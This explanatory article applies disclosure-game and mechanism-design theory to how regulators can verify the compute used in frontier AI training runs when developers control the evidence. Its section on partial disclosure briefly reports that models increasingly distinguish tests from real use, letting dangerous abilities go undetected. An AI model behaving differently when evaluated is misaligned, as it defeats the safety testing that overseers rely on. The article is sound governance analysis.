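# Hard-evidence disclosure and what regulators can verify about frontier training runs

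## Training runs, regulators and checkable proof

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and the company that trains one knows far more about the training than any government regulator. Suppose the company cannot forge proof but may choose which true, checkable facts to show. The question is what the regulator can then establish about the training, and which of its decisions still work when the company withholds unfavourable facts. The answer matters because regulators often decide who faces closer scrutiny by how much computing went into training a model. States may also refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

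### What a training run consists of

A frontier model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. Developers first collect, filter and standardise data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In post-training, developers adapt the base model by fine-tuning it on narrower datasets and by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets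 their specification.

According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", so part of the student's ability comes from computing done outside its own training.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that the chips carried out. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents the database of the research group Epoch AI, counts pre-training and fine-tuning together. Some developers publish a figure, and for other models Epoch AI estimates one from the model's design and data, the hardware and running time, the cost, or the model's scores on standard tests. Its 90% confidence intervals range from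 a factor of three either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 either way for speculative estimates. In December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4×10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data reported that about half of the notable models had no figure, and that many of these were the newest leading models.

A training run also leaves records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer periodically logs a snapshot of the weights and an index of the data in use. A checker can then rerun training from one snapshot and see whether the result matches the next one. A run's training transcript is the full set of data, code, settings and saved model states from which someone could replay it.

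### What a regulator may want to know

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share with governments what they could not safely publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what that could cover. The list includes:

- the start and end dates, and the expected number of operations;
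- the training data, for instance whether it contains biological sequences, which bear on biological risks;
- the expected capabilities, and how the company will watch for surprises;
- the location, ownership and total computing power of the cluster (the linked group of chips that does the work);
- the security measures;
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

A regulator can check some of these facts against one another. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between computing, data and performance, so a run's duration, operation count, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. If they are not, Belfield notes, the regulator has reason to ask further questions. But a developer that understated every figure in proportion would still pass this check.

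Governments also want reassurance that nobody in their jurisdiction is conducting a secret run. Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that developers used computing as they declared. The second is to confirm that there were no undeclared uses, which means accounting for the work of every known data centre and ruling out hidden ones. A perfect record of one run helps with the first task but leaves most of the second undone. Baker and colleagues add that proof of compliance with a technical limit, such as a maximum number of operations, does not establish whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

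Regulators cannot simply inspect training runs themselves, because AI companies typically keep their datasets, model designs, weights and training procedures private, and trade-secret protections often block disclosure, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing as one of the most promising things to verify, because large clusters are physical, measurable and hard to conceal, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The board says outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing is done and how it is divided between training and use. Sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and install, so in its view a step-by-step approach would have to begin with other techniques, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails (logs that are difficult to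 falsify).

### False, partial and unknown

The simplest way for a company to mislead a regulator is to lie, for example by performing 1.2×10^26 operations and reporting 0.8×10^26. Checkable records are a remedy for this if the regulator can insist on seeing the right ones. But a regulator can also end up with a wrong picture when nobody has lied.

A disclosure that is true but incomplete is harder to deal with. A company can accurately report the size of its final training run and leave out everything that led up to it, including smaller-scale experiments, the generation of artificial data, and models it trained but never released. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024.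 For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of computing operations was probably larger than their share of spending, but a figure for the final run alone would still omit a great deal.

Whether the omission misleads depends on what the rule counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute used to develop a model, because a narrower definition would let companies exclude activities integral to the work. A broad definition closes that loophole but makes the proof harder, since the developer must document months of scattered experiments as well as one large training run.

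A duty to disclose cannot reveal facts that the developer itself does not know, however honest it is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for the people who built them, because methods for reading a network's inner workings are still inadequate. Belfield points out that scaling laws are inexact and that training can produce surprises. Testing fills only some of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

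### Hard evidence and cheap talk

Economists have studied the partial showing closely, and their main distinction concerns what makes a message believable. Hard evidence is a fact or record that someone can show only if it is true. Its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker could make whether or not it is true. The term carries no accusation. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", a remark that appears in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, that was cheap talk in this sense even if every word was accurate. (GPUs are the chips most commonly used for training.)

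Cheap talk, meaning claims made without evidence, can carry information when people in different situations want different things. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, in their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2025), trace the standard account of this to a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. For example, a patient with a sore knee and a patient with a sore shoulder want different treatment, so a doctor can believe each about where it hurts. Cheap talk stops being informative when the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, as when a lawyer seeks a favourable ruling or a seller wants a sale. Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that in such settings nobody can credibly communicate information without evidence.

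A developer that wants lighter duties regardless of what it has trained is in the seller's position. Companies have the same reason to say "We stayed under the limit" whether or not they did, so the claim alone should not change the regulator's view. Penalties for lies discovered later would change this, because companies that exceeded the limit would then risk more by making the claim.

### Types and what they can prove

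In the survey's basic model, a type, written t, is one possible full description of the developer's situation, covering what it ran and what it can prove about it. T is the set of all possible types. Two companies that trained identical AI models are different types if one kept its saved weights and the other deleted them. The developer knows its own type, while the regulator has only probabilities over T. Because the developer knows its type, the type cannot include an ability that the developer has not discovered, though it can include the test results that the developer holds.

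Each type has an evidence set M(t), which contains every message that the type is able to send. A message can be a document, a log or a demonstration. Sending message m proves that the sender is one of the types able to send it, and nothing more. In symbols, m proves the event

M⁻¹(m) = {t ∈ T : m ∈ M(t)}.

What a document proves therefore depends on who else could have sent it. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a house deed in the holder's name. Strictly, the deed proves that the holder either has owned a house or has acquired a forged document. If forgery is impossible, it proves ownership. Treating training records as proof likewise assumes that developers cannot forge them, and whether that is true is a question for engineers.

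Their main illustration is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. There are two types, p (can play) and n (cannot), and two messages, c (a classical sonata) and r (random banging on the keys). The player can do either, so M(p) = {c, r}. The non-player can only bang, so M(n) = {r}. Playing the sonata proves the event {p}. Banging proves only {p, n}, which the listener already knew, because a good pianist can play badly on purpose. Someone who cannot play can therefore never prove it.

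It may thus be possible to prove a claim when it is true but impossible to prove its opposite when the opposite is true. Training seems at first to work this way. A company that did an enormous run can replay part of it for a checker. A company that did only a small run can replay it too, but that does not prove the run was small, because a company that did a larger run could choose to show only a small piece of it.

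The model can be written equivalently as a list of the events that each type can prove. The non-player can prove only T, the set of all types, which proves nothing, while the player can prove {p} or T. Evidence must be true, so a type can never rule itself out, and every type that a piece of evidence doesn't rule out must also be able to present it. For example, if a log doesn't rule out that a developer trained at twice the stated size, then a developer that did so could have shown the same log. Much of the theory also assumes normality, which means that every type can present everything it could prove, with no limit of time, cost or secrecy.

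### A cluster and a threshold

In a simple example, a developer has a cluster that can perform 2×10^26 operations in the period a rule covers. The training that counts under the rule used 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6×10^26 operations. The developer knows which total is correct, but the regulator does not. Legal duties apply above 10^26 operations, and the developer always prefers fewer duties.

The example's numbers are realistic, though modest by the standards of late 2026. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a widely used training chip, at 9.89×10^14 operations a second, and assume that pre-training achieves between 15% and 35% of that peak. At 25%, about 104,000 H800s would perform 2×10^26 operations in 90 days. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is more than nine times the example's threshold. Outside estimates would not show which of the four possibilities is true. Even with Epoch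 AI's narrowest margin, a factor of three, an estimate of 0.8×10^26 covers everything from about 0.27 to 2.4×10^26, a range that includes all four.

Two kinds of hard evidence could help a regulator narrow down how much computation a developer used. One is lower-bound evidence, which proves that the developer did at least a certain amount. A training transcript can serve as this evidence because a checker who replays it learns that someone performed the work. A developer that used 1.2×10^26 operations can prove the full total, or disclose only enough to prove 0.8×10^26 or 0.4×10^26.

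To prove that a developer used at most a certain amount of compute for training, upper-bound evidence must cover the rest of the cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the developer proves what each workload was and shows that the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If a developer had capacity for 2×10^26 operations and trained with 0.8×10^26, it would have to show that the other 1.2×10^26 went to something else, such as serving customers. If it could explain only 0.8×10^26 of that remainder, 0.4×10^26 would be unexplained, and it would have proved only that training used at most 1.2×10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another method, showing that some chips could not have taken part in the run. An operator might divide them into small groups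 with connections too slow for the constant exchange of updates that a large run requires.

If each kind of evidence works perfectly, the four types can prove the following (all figures ×10^26):

| Developer's total | Do duties apply? | Lower-bound evidence can prove | Upper-bound evidence can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | at least 0.4 | at most 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 |
| 0.8 | No | at least 0.4 or 0.8 | at most 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 |
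| 1.2 | Yes | at least 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 | at most 1.2 or 1.6 |
| 1.6 | Yes | at least 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 | at most 1.6 |

All four types can prove "at least 0.4" and "at most 1.6", so neither statement helps the regulator tell them apart. With lower-bound evidence alone, the largest developer can prove that it is large, but the smallest cannot prove that it is small. The reverse is true with upper-bound evidence alone. Which duties the regulator can enforce with each kind of evidence is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies what rules can achieve when the people subject to them hold private information. The table also assumes that the regulator knows about every chip the developer can use. If the developer could secretly rent a second cluster abroad, a complete account of the first would put no upper limit on its total.

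## Disclosure games: what a developer's silence reveals

In a disclosure game, the regulator makes no promises about how it will respond. It looks at whatever the developer shows, estimates the truth and acts on its estimate. In equilibrium, the developer shows whatever serves it best given the regulator's response, and the regulator draws correct conclusions given what each type of developer shows. In the simplest version of the game, the regulator always learns the truth, even though nobody forces the developer to show anything.

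### Unraveling

In the cluster example, the four possible totals (0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6×10^26 operations) are equally likely, and the developer has perfect upper-bound evidence. For now, we assume that the regulator sends more inspectors the higher its estimate, so the developer wants a low estimate. If no type ever disclosed any evidence, the estimate would be the average, 1.0×10^26 operations.

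That cannot last. The proof starts with the smallest run and works upwards (all figures ×10^26):

1. A developer that used 0.4 can prove "at most 0.4", which leaves only one possibility. It will not settle for a higher estimate, so in equilibrium the regulator's estimate for it is exactly 0.4. No larger run can be sending the same message, because the average would then be above 0.4.
2. Whatever a developer that used 0.8 shows, the regulator can now rule out 0.4, so its estimate is at least 0.8. If the estimate were any higher, the developer would do better to prove "at most 0.8". Its estimate is therefore exactly 0.8, and again no larger run can be sending the same message.
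3. The same reasoning gives a developer that used 1.2 an estimate of exactly 1.2.
4. Only 1.6 is left. This developer has nothing useful to prove, and when it stays silent the regulator concludes that it used 1.6.

Economists call this chain of inference unraveling, and two papers from the same year established it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers can work this out by understanding the seller's motives, even if they have no experience of the seller. Grossman assumes that the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, since such a seller has the most to gain by misleading. On these assumptions,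 a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

The regulator holds skeptical beliefs: it assumes the worst type that fits the evidence shown. It reads "at most 1.2" as 1.2 and silence as 1.6. The developer's best reply is to rule out everything worse than the truth, which makes the skeptical belief correct. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and offers regulated firms and their regulators as one application. Milgrom also points out that the argument rests on a strong assumption, that the listener can check both the facts shown and the statement "I have reported everything I know."

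Unraveling also depends on the kind of evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that when each type can either prove something or stay silent, full disclosure is the only outcome if every type can prove a statement of which it is the worst case. Upper-bound evidence meets this condition, since 0.8 is the worst case of "at most 0.8". With only lower-bound evidence, which does not meet it, developers with larger runs would gain nothing by proving their size, and the estimate would stay at 1.0 for everyone.

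### Missing proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In the model economists took from this paper, the audience cannot tell whether the manager has any information to disclose.

For a training run, let v be the share of the cluster's work that was not training covered by the rule. All values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate of v to be high. With probability q, the developer has records that prove v exactly. Otherwise, it has no records and cannot prove that it has none.

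Call the regulator's estimate after silence v*. A developer with records shows them if v is above v* and withholds them if v is below it. The silent developers are therefore a mixture of those with no proof and those with an unfavourable v, so the estimate must satisfy

v* = E[v | no evidence or v ≤ v*],

where E stands for the average. Developers without proof make up a fraction 1 − q of the total, and their average v is ½. Developers that are hiding proof make up a fraction q × v*, and their average is v*/2. Hence

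v* = [(1 − q)/2 + q(v*)²/2] / [(1 − q) + qv*].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (v*)² = (1 − q)(1 − v*)². If s is the square root of 1 − q, this becomes v* = s(1 − v*), and so

v* = s/(1 + s).

| Chance q of having proof | Estimate v* after silence | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
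| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the estimate falls to zero and full unraveling returns, but slowly. Even when 99% of developers have proof, about one in eleven of those withholds it. The estimate is also too low for some silent developers and too high for others. At q = 0.9, a developer that gave 90% of its cluster to other work but lost the logs gets the same estimate, 0.24, as one hiding a v of 0.05.

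A regulator could raise q by requiring developers to keep logs. The model assumes that chance alone decides who has proof, but a real developer that expects its records to look bad has a reason not to keep them.

A firm's silence looks worse the longer it lasts. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Shin (2003) in which a firm runs several projects and may receive proof of each project's success or failure at any of several dates. In one equilibrium, the firm reveals every success immediately and never reveals a failure. As time passes without news, investors grow more confident that the firm is hiding a failure, so a success announced late raises the share price more than one announced early. A regulator waiting for safety test results could reason the same way if it knew roughly when they were due.

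### Costly proof

Unraveling can also fail when everyone knows that the developer has proof, if showing it is expensive. The standard model is by Verrecchia (1983). Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives its threshold in a few lines. Let disclosure cost c, in the same units as the estimate. The developer discloses if v is at least T, where T satisfies

T − c = E[v | v ≤ T].

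A developer at the threshold gets T − c by disclosing, which equals the regulator's estimate if it stays silent. If all values of v from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that estimate is T/2, the average of the values below T, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, every developer with v below 0.2 stays silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, they all do. The regulator's estimate is still right on average, but the regulator cannot tell the silent developers apart.

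Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model suits cases such as clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders do not know. By that test, disclosure costs better explain silence about the size of a run, since a developer knows at least roughly how much computing it paid for. Dye's model better explains silence about a dangerous ability, since the developer may never have tested for it.

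Grossman considers the case where proving quality is too expensive. The seller can then guarantee against something easy to observe later, such as a car breaking down. Poor cars break down more often, so buyers suspect that a seller who refuses to give a full guarantee has a poor car. An AI developer could similarly promise compensation for harm, but victims could collect only as much as the developer was able to pay.

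The regulator's attention is limited too. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the seller's N facts. The seller shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact shown. A fixed order of disclosure can help the buyer learn more. In an example by Fishman and Hagerty (1990), which Ben-Porath and colleagues retell, a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller has time to prove only one. The buyer learns little if the seller picks a good feature at random, but if both sides expect to see the first good feature on a fixed list, a seller who proves the fourth reveals that the first three are bad. A regulator with time to check only one part of a data centre's logs would likewise learn more if both sides expected a fixed order.

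### Warnings that reach a rival

How much a disclosure harms a developer can depend on what a competitor learns from it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that knows how advanced its research is and whether its tests have produced proof of a dangerous capability. A laboratory with proof can issue a public warning or stay silent. The warning proves only that the capability exists. Defenders can use it to protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may also conclude that it is falling behind and start its next training run sooner.

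Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival chases them, so they withhold their findings more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of the sender's progress. If the rival responded to every warning by chasing, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings to make the chase worthwhile, so over a wide range of conditions it chases only some of the time.

In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of projects produce a dangerous finding, and 70% of those projects are advanced. Advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. On these figures, outsiders learn very little from a laboratory's silence, because the chance that a silent laboratory has a dangerous finding is about 16%, compared with 20% for a laboratory picked at random.

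Rewarding disclosure can backfire. When Ding raises the laboratory's private return from a warning from 4 to 7 units, reporting rises to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and overall accident risk ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. A confidential channel to defenders works better, even if it reaches fewer of them. With the return at 4, adding this channel cuts the rival's response to public warnings from 61% to 8%, raises reporting by advanced laboratories to 31%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

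Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The result also depends on the rival being able to close the lead, since news of a lead beyond reach would discourage it. The motivating case was Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding writes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the mechanism gives regulators a reason to accept evidence in confidence, since this removes the drawbacks of disclosure that come from rivals.

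### Yes-or-no decisions

So far, a better estimate has always brought the developer better treatment. Under many rules, however, duties either apply or do not. Suppose that duties apply above 10^26 operations, and that the regulator imposes them only if its estimate is above that line. The four possible totals, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times 10^26 operations, now have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The average is 0.8 times 10^26, so a regulator that knows nothing more does not impose the duties.

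There is then an equilibrium in which nobody discloses anything. The developer with the smallest run could prove its size, but it has no reason to do so because the regulator would clear it anyway. Because small runs stay silent, the regulator has no reason to suspect a silent developer, and the 30% of developers that are over the threshold escape their duties. Ben-Porath and colleagues show more generally that this can happen whenever the decision-maker would accept the average type.

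In the skeptical equilibrium, the regulator treats silence as a sign of a large run, so developers below the threshold prove that they are below it, and only those above it stay silent. Both are equilibria, and the theory does not determine which one will occur. A regulator that wants the skeptical one may have to commit in advance to treating silence this way.

Vague evidence can get a run over the limit cleared even when the regulator would not clear the average run. Suppose a total of 1.6 has a probability of 40% and the other totals 20% each, so the average is 1.12. Suppose also that every developer that can prove "at most 1.2" does so and shows nothing more precise. The average total in that group is 0.8, so the regulator clears them all, including the developer that used 1.2. Developers with smaller runs could have exposed it by proving more, but they gain nothing by doing so. A regulator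 can avoid this by requiring proof that the total is within the limit, "at most 1.0", and treating anything weaker as silence.

### Evidence under joint control

A developer may not own all the evidence. To account for a whole cluster, it may need records that belong to a cloud provider or to that provider's other customers. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos (2025) of two parties who both know the facts about themselves and each other. The parties can publish everything or nothing, and either can block publication. The audience sees only what they publish, so it never learns who blocked publication.

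In one equilibrium, each party agrees to publish only if the truth about it is better than what the audience would assume after silence. If each party's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the audience's estimate after silence is 0.38 for both. They publish only 38% of the time, although complete proof always exists. For each party, this works like Dye's model, with the other party's veto in place of missing records. A developer with a small, harmless run may stay silent because a cloud customer has something to hide. The regulator could weaken the veto by collecting each party's records separately where possible.

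### Choosing what to train and what to test

The option to withhold evidence also affects decisions made long before disclosure. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, consider a manager who secretly picks one of two projects. One is certain to be worth 4. The other is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, so it is worth 3 on average. With probability q, the manager later receives proof of the outcome and can show or hide it. The manager cares only about what observers think the project is worth.

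Suppose observers expect the safe project. They then value it at 4 even if the manager shows nothing. A manager who secretly switches to the risky project shows the outcome if it is 6, and hides it if it is 0 and still gets 4. The average payoff is

(1 − q) × 4 + q × (½ × 4 + ½ × 6) = 4 + q,

which is better than 4. The safe project is therefore not an equilibrium. When q is no more than one half, the only equilibrium is for the manager to choose the risky project. Observers see through this and value it correctly, so on average the manager gets 3, three quarters of what the safe project would have brought. The manager would be better off with no control over disclosure.

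In the general model, the manager can hide bad outcomes, which limits how much they hurt him and makes risky projects more attractive. He also favours projects that are more likely to produce something to show. For an AI developer, this would mean preferring a training method that might produce an impressive safety result over a more dependable one with a better average. The incentive is weaker if the developer also cares about the true outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the equilibrium value never falls below 50% of the best available expected value, although it can come arbitrarily close to that. This bound applies only to the model's measure of value, which leaves out harm to third parties.

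Developers also choose their tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), whose work Ben-Porath and colleagues summarise, study someone who cannot change the truth but can choose how to test for it and whether to reveal the result. In equilibrium, this person picks a test that makes the audience's estimate after silence as low as possible. Any other choice would be unstable. If the audience expected a test that made silence look less bad, the person could secretly switch to the equilibrium test, reveal good results, and benefit from the audience's higher estimate after silence when the results were bad.

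Whether this gives the regulator good information depends on which tests are available. In the earlier example with v, when q = 0.5, a useless test always gives an estimate of 0.5, so the regulator's estimate after silence is also 0.5. A perfect test lowers the estimate after silence to 0.41, and the developer prefers it to the useless one. But a crude test that reports only whether v is above or below 0.41 has the same effect, so the developer has no reason to prefer the perfect test to the crude one. A regulator shown a "pass" on the crude test would know only that v is above 0.41.

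### How far the assumptions hold for training

It is reasonable to assume that developers want regulators to think their training runs are small. But a company may also want investors and customers to believe that its run was enormous, as Brockman's public remark about 100,000 GPUs suggests. This incentive can lead the company to reveal evidence that the run was at least a certain size, which no regulator could have persuaded it to disclose.

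The assumption that developers always have the right proof and can easily show it is harder to accept. In the cluster example, unraveling relies on evidence that puts an upper bound on the size of a run. Some of the necessary records may be missing, contain trade secrets or belong to other companies. So even though a developer can easily know the size of its own run, it may struggle to prove to a regulator that the run was no larger than it claims.

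Skepticism also requires the regulator to know what the developer could have shown. A regulator that has never heard of a particular log or test will not notice that the developer left it out. Even a regulator that does notice may not draw a harsh enough conclusion. Experiments can test whether people are as skeptical as the theory requires.

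## Mechanism design: which decisions work when one developer controls the proof

In a disclosure game, the regulator chooses its response after seeing the evidence. It could instead publish a procedure in advance, including its response to every possible submission, and commit to following it. Economists call such a procedure a mechanism. The regulator starts with a decision rule, f, which assigns each type of developer, t, the treatment the regulator wants for it, f(t). For example, f might assign full duties to developers with runs above 10^26 operations and exempt all others. The rule is implementable if some mechanism gives every type the treatment f assigns to it, even though each developer submits only what serves its own interests.

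### When honest reports are not enough

A regulator could use questionnaires, hearings, staged audits or any mixture of these, so it could never check every mechanism that might implement a given rule. In problems without evidence, the revelation principle makes such a search unnecessary. If any mechanism implements a rule, so does a simple one in which each party reports its type and has no reason to lie.

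Green and Laffont (1986) showed in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* that the revelation principle can fail when the truth limits what a party can say. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) explain in *Score-based mechanisms* that whether it holds depends on which types a party can imitate and which types those types can imitate in turn.

In the cluster example (all figures ×10^26), suppose the regulator wants to exempt developers that used 0.8 but not those that used 1.2. Its only check is a crude audit, which catches a developer that understates its total by 0.8 or more but misses an understatement of 0.4. A developer that used 1.2 can therefore report 0.8 without being caught, but not 0.4, while one that used 0.8 can report 0.4. If the regulator exempts everyone who reports 0.8, developers at 1.2 will report 0.8 too. It does better to exempt only those who report 0.4. Developers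 at 0.8 then understate their totals and get the exemption, while those at 1.2 cannot get it. The rule works only because some developers misreport, so no mechanism that relies on honest reports could achieve the same result.

Green and Laffont's "nested range condition" excludes such cases by requiring that if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. When it holds, the regulator need only consider decision rules under which developers report honestly.

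Most of this literature assumes that evidence can be falsified either freely or not at all. Perez-Richet and Skreta allow for cases in between, as when parents give a fake address to get a child into a popular school, and find that the best mechanism may even have participants falsify their scores. If a developer could forge its logs by spending enough money, the results below would not apply directly.

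### Normality and maximal evidence

In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (2002), Bull and Watson build their theory on documents and objects that the holder can present or hide. A mechanism can reward the holder for presenting them but must leave the choice to the holder.

In Bull and Watson's definition, evidence is normal if every type t has a message m*(t) in its evidence set M(t) that meets the following condition for every other type t′:

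m*(t) ∈ M(t′) only if M(t) ⊆ M(t′).

In words, any type that can send m*(t) can also send every other message that t can. This message is t's maximal evidence, and sending it proves as much as sending all of t's messages together. For a developer that used 0.8 and has perfect upper-bound evidence, the maximal evidence is "at most 0.8", which makes "at most 1.2" and "at most 1.6" redundant.

Evidence is always normal if a party may present any combination of its documents, since the complete set is then maximal. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a pianist whose evidence is not normal. She can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, so whichever she plays, listeners cannot tell her from someone who knows only that style.

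Bull and Watson prove that if evidence is normal, a regulator needs only a simple mechanism, in which the developer reports its type and hands over its maximal evidence at the same time. Further rounds of questions and answers would not make any more rules implementable. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) derives a similar principle for parties that can combine their messages freely. The regulator asks for maximal evidence because the more a type proves about itself, the fewer other types can copy its submission.

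### The conditions for implementability

For a single developer with normal evidence, Ben-Porath and colleagues reduce the problem to two conditions. Let u(a, t) be the value that type t places on treatment a.

- **Imitation:** if type t can send m*(t′), then u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t). No type gains by presenting another type's maximal evidence when it is able to.
- **Deterrence:** for every message m that is not maximal evidence for any type, there is some response q such that u(f(t), t) ≥ u(q, t) for every type t able to send m. The regulator can therefore make every incomplete showing unattractive.

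A rule is implementable if it meets both conditions, and otherwise it is not.

Deterrence can fail when types prefer different treatments. In an example by Bull and Watson, type X can show document Q or R, and type Y can show R or S. X prefers one of two possible treatments and Y prefers the other, and the regulator wants to give each type the one it likes less. Both types can present R, and whichever treatment follows, one of them will prefer it to the treatment it was supposed to get. Deterrence fails here even though neither type can imitate the other by presenting its maximal evidence.

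This difficulty disappears if all types rank the treatments in the same order, from lenient to harsh. The regulator can respond to any incomplete showing with the harshest treatment in its rule, and no type will prefer that to its own. Only the imitation condition is left. Under normality, type t can send m*(t′) exactly when M(t′) ⊆ M(t), so a rule f is implementable if and only if

f(t) is at least as lenient as f(t′) whenever M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

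A developer that can show everything another developer can show must be treated at least as leniently. Otherwise, it would withhold its extra evidence and submit only what the other developer submits.

### The cluster example solved

These papers do not discuss AI training, but the theorem applies directly to the cluster example. The regulator decides whether duties apply at each of the four totals, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible decision rules. It wants the one that exempts developers at 0.4 and 0.8 and imposes duties on those at 1.2 and 1.6.

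With perfect upper-bound evidence, a developer with a smaller run can prove everything that one with a larger run can, and more. The regulator must therefore treat smaller runs at least as leniently as larger ones. Five of the 16 rules do so, including the one the regulator wants. To implement that rule, it applies duties unless the developer proves that its total is at most 10^26. A developer that used 0.8 × 10^26 can prove this, but one that used 1.2 × 10^26 can prove only that its total is at most 1.2 × 10^26, so it is not exempt.

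With lower-bound evidence alone, a developer with a larger run can prove everything a developer with a smaller run can, so the regulator must treat larger runs at least as leniently as smaller ones. If it also wants to treat them at least as strictly, it must treat every developer alike. Questionnaires and hearings cannot change this if the regulator learns only what the developer chooses to submit.

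With both kinds of evidence, each developer can prove its exact total. None can present another's maximal evidence, so every rule is implementable, even an odd one that exempts only developers at 1.2.

| Evidence the developer controls | Constraint on the regulator | Implementable rules, out of 16 | Can duties apply only above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same treatment for all | 2 | No |
| Lower-bound only | Larger runs get treatment at least as lenient | 5 | No |
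| Upper-bound only | Smaller runs get treatment at least as lenient | 5 | Yes |
| Both | None | 16 | Yes |

If some developers' records have gaps, the regulator has to accept some mistakes. A developer that used 0.8 but has incomplete records may be able to prove only "at most 1.2". It then has the same evidence as a developer that used 1.2 and has perfect records, so every mechanism must treat the two alike. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, express such limits as the "L-principle". If every statement available to a deserving type is also available to at least one of a group of undeserving types, then the probabilities of a wrong decision about the deserving type and about each type in the group add up to at least one.

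The regulator can still choose which mistake to make. Suppose the four totals have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a third of the developers at 0.8 have such gaps. If the regulator accepts "at most 1.2" as proof, it wrongly exempts the 20% of developers that used 1.2. If it requires "at most 1.0", it wrongly imposes duties on the 10% of developers that used 0.8 but have gaps. Requiring the stricter proof is better if both mistakes are equally harmful, and better still if wrongly exempting a large run does more harm.

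### Permissions, exemptions and punishments

The theorem supports rules that make the developer prove something to gain. A regulator can require permission for training and grant it only if the developer proves the run will stay within a limit, provided such proof exists. It can apply full duties by default and exempt developers who prove they qualify. It can also charge a fee that falls as the developer proves a lower maximum.

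A punishment that depends on the developer's own admission does not work. If a regulator fines any company whose submitted records prove more than 10^26 operations, a company over the limit will submit only records that prove a smaller amount. A pause that begins only when a laboratory reports a dangerous test result has the same weakness if the laboratory can leave the result out. Some companies might report anyway out of conscience or fear of exposure, but the rule gives them no incentive to.

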